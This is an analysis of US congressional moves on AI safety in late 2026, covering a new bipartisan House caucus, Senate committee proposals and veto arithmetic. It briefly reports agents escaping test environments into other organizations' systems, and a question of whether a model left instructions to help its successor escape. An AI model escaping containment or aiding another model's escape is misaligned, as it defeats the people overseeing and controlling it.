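On November 19, 2026, 26 House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven are Republicans. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) describes that number as surprising given the White House's opposition to heavy regulation. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, leads the caucus with Moran and Beyer. They cited the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which Anthropic's agents escaped their test environments and reached other organizations' systems.

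The caucus plans to propose and endorse bills, and bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief members soon after a serious incident. Whitesides said most other groups in the House focused on educating members or on legislation within their own party. A caucus is informal, so it can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. It could still be useful if it finds out early which limits some Republicans would vote for.

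Senate Democrats were meanwhile debating whether AI needs its own committee. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado revived the idea on November 19 in a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who were competing to be majority leader. He wanted a committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves without human direction (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

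Van Hollen responded with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that Van Hollen also wanted mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers, and more oversight by existing committees. Schumer had recently named electricity costs from data centers as one of his priorities for 2027.

A dedicated committee would let senators and staff build expertise, which Durbin and others said Congress lacked. It might also stop Commerce, Judiciary and Homeland Security from each holding a separate introductory hearing every few months. But the Senate would have to decide whether the committee could write and report bills. Without that power, which the House select committee on China also lacks, its hearings could easily become a substitute for legislation. Setting it up would also take time, while the existing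 committees can begin in January.

Democrats already have plans. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath, Trahan intends to pursue independent testing and clearer liability, and Lofgren hopes to chair the House Science Committee. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, so a Democrat will have to decide whether to continue his OpenAI investigation. Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, would be an obvious candidate to succeed him.

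Passing a law will be harder. Hickenlooper's letter said that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even with all 56 votes, they would need four Republicans to end debate and 11 to override a veto. In the House, if they hold 258 seats and everyone votes, they would need about 32 Republicans to override a veto, and the new caucus has seven.

Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, as the policy analyst Ed Mills suggested in the Reuters article republished by Claims Journal. This would make a veto harder for Trump, but Democrats would still need enough Republican votes to pass the combined bill in the Senate. A narrow emergency power seems more likely to pass this way than a license, because Guthrie and Moran already support a kill switch. Mills also thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

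Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. From January, a Democratic-led committee could require an OpenAI executive to testify under oath and ask again whether one of the company's models left instructions to help the next one escape.
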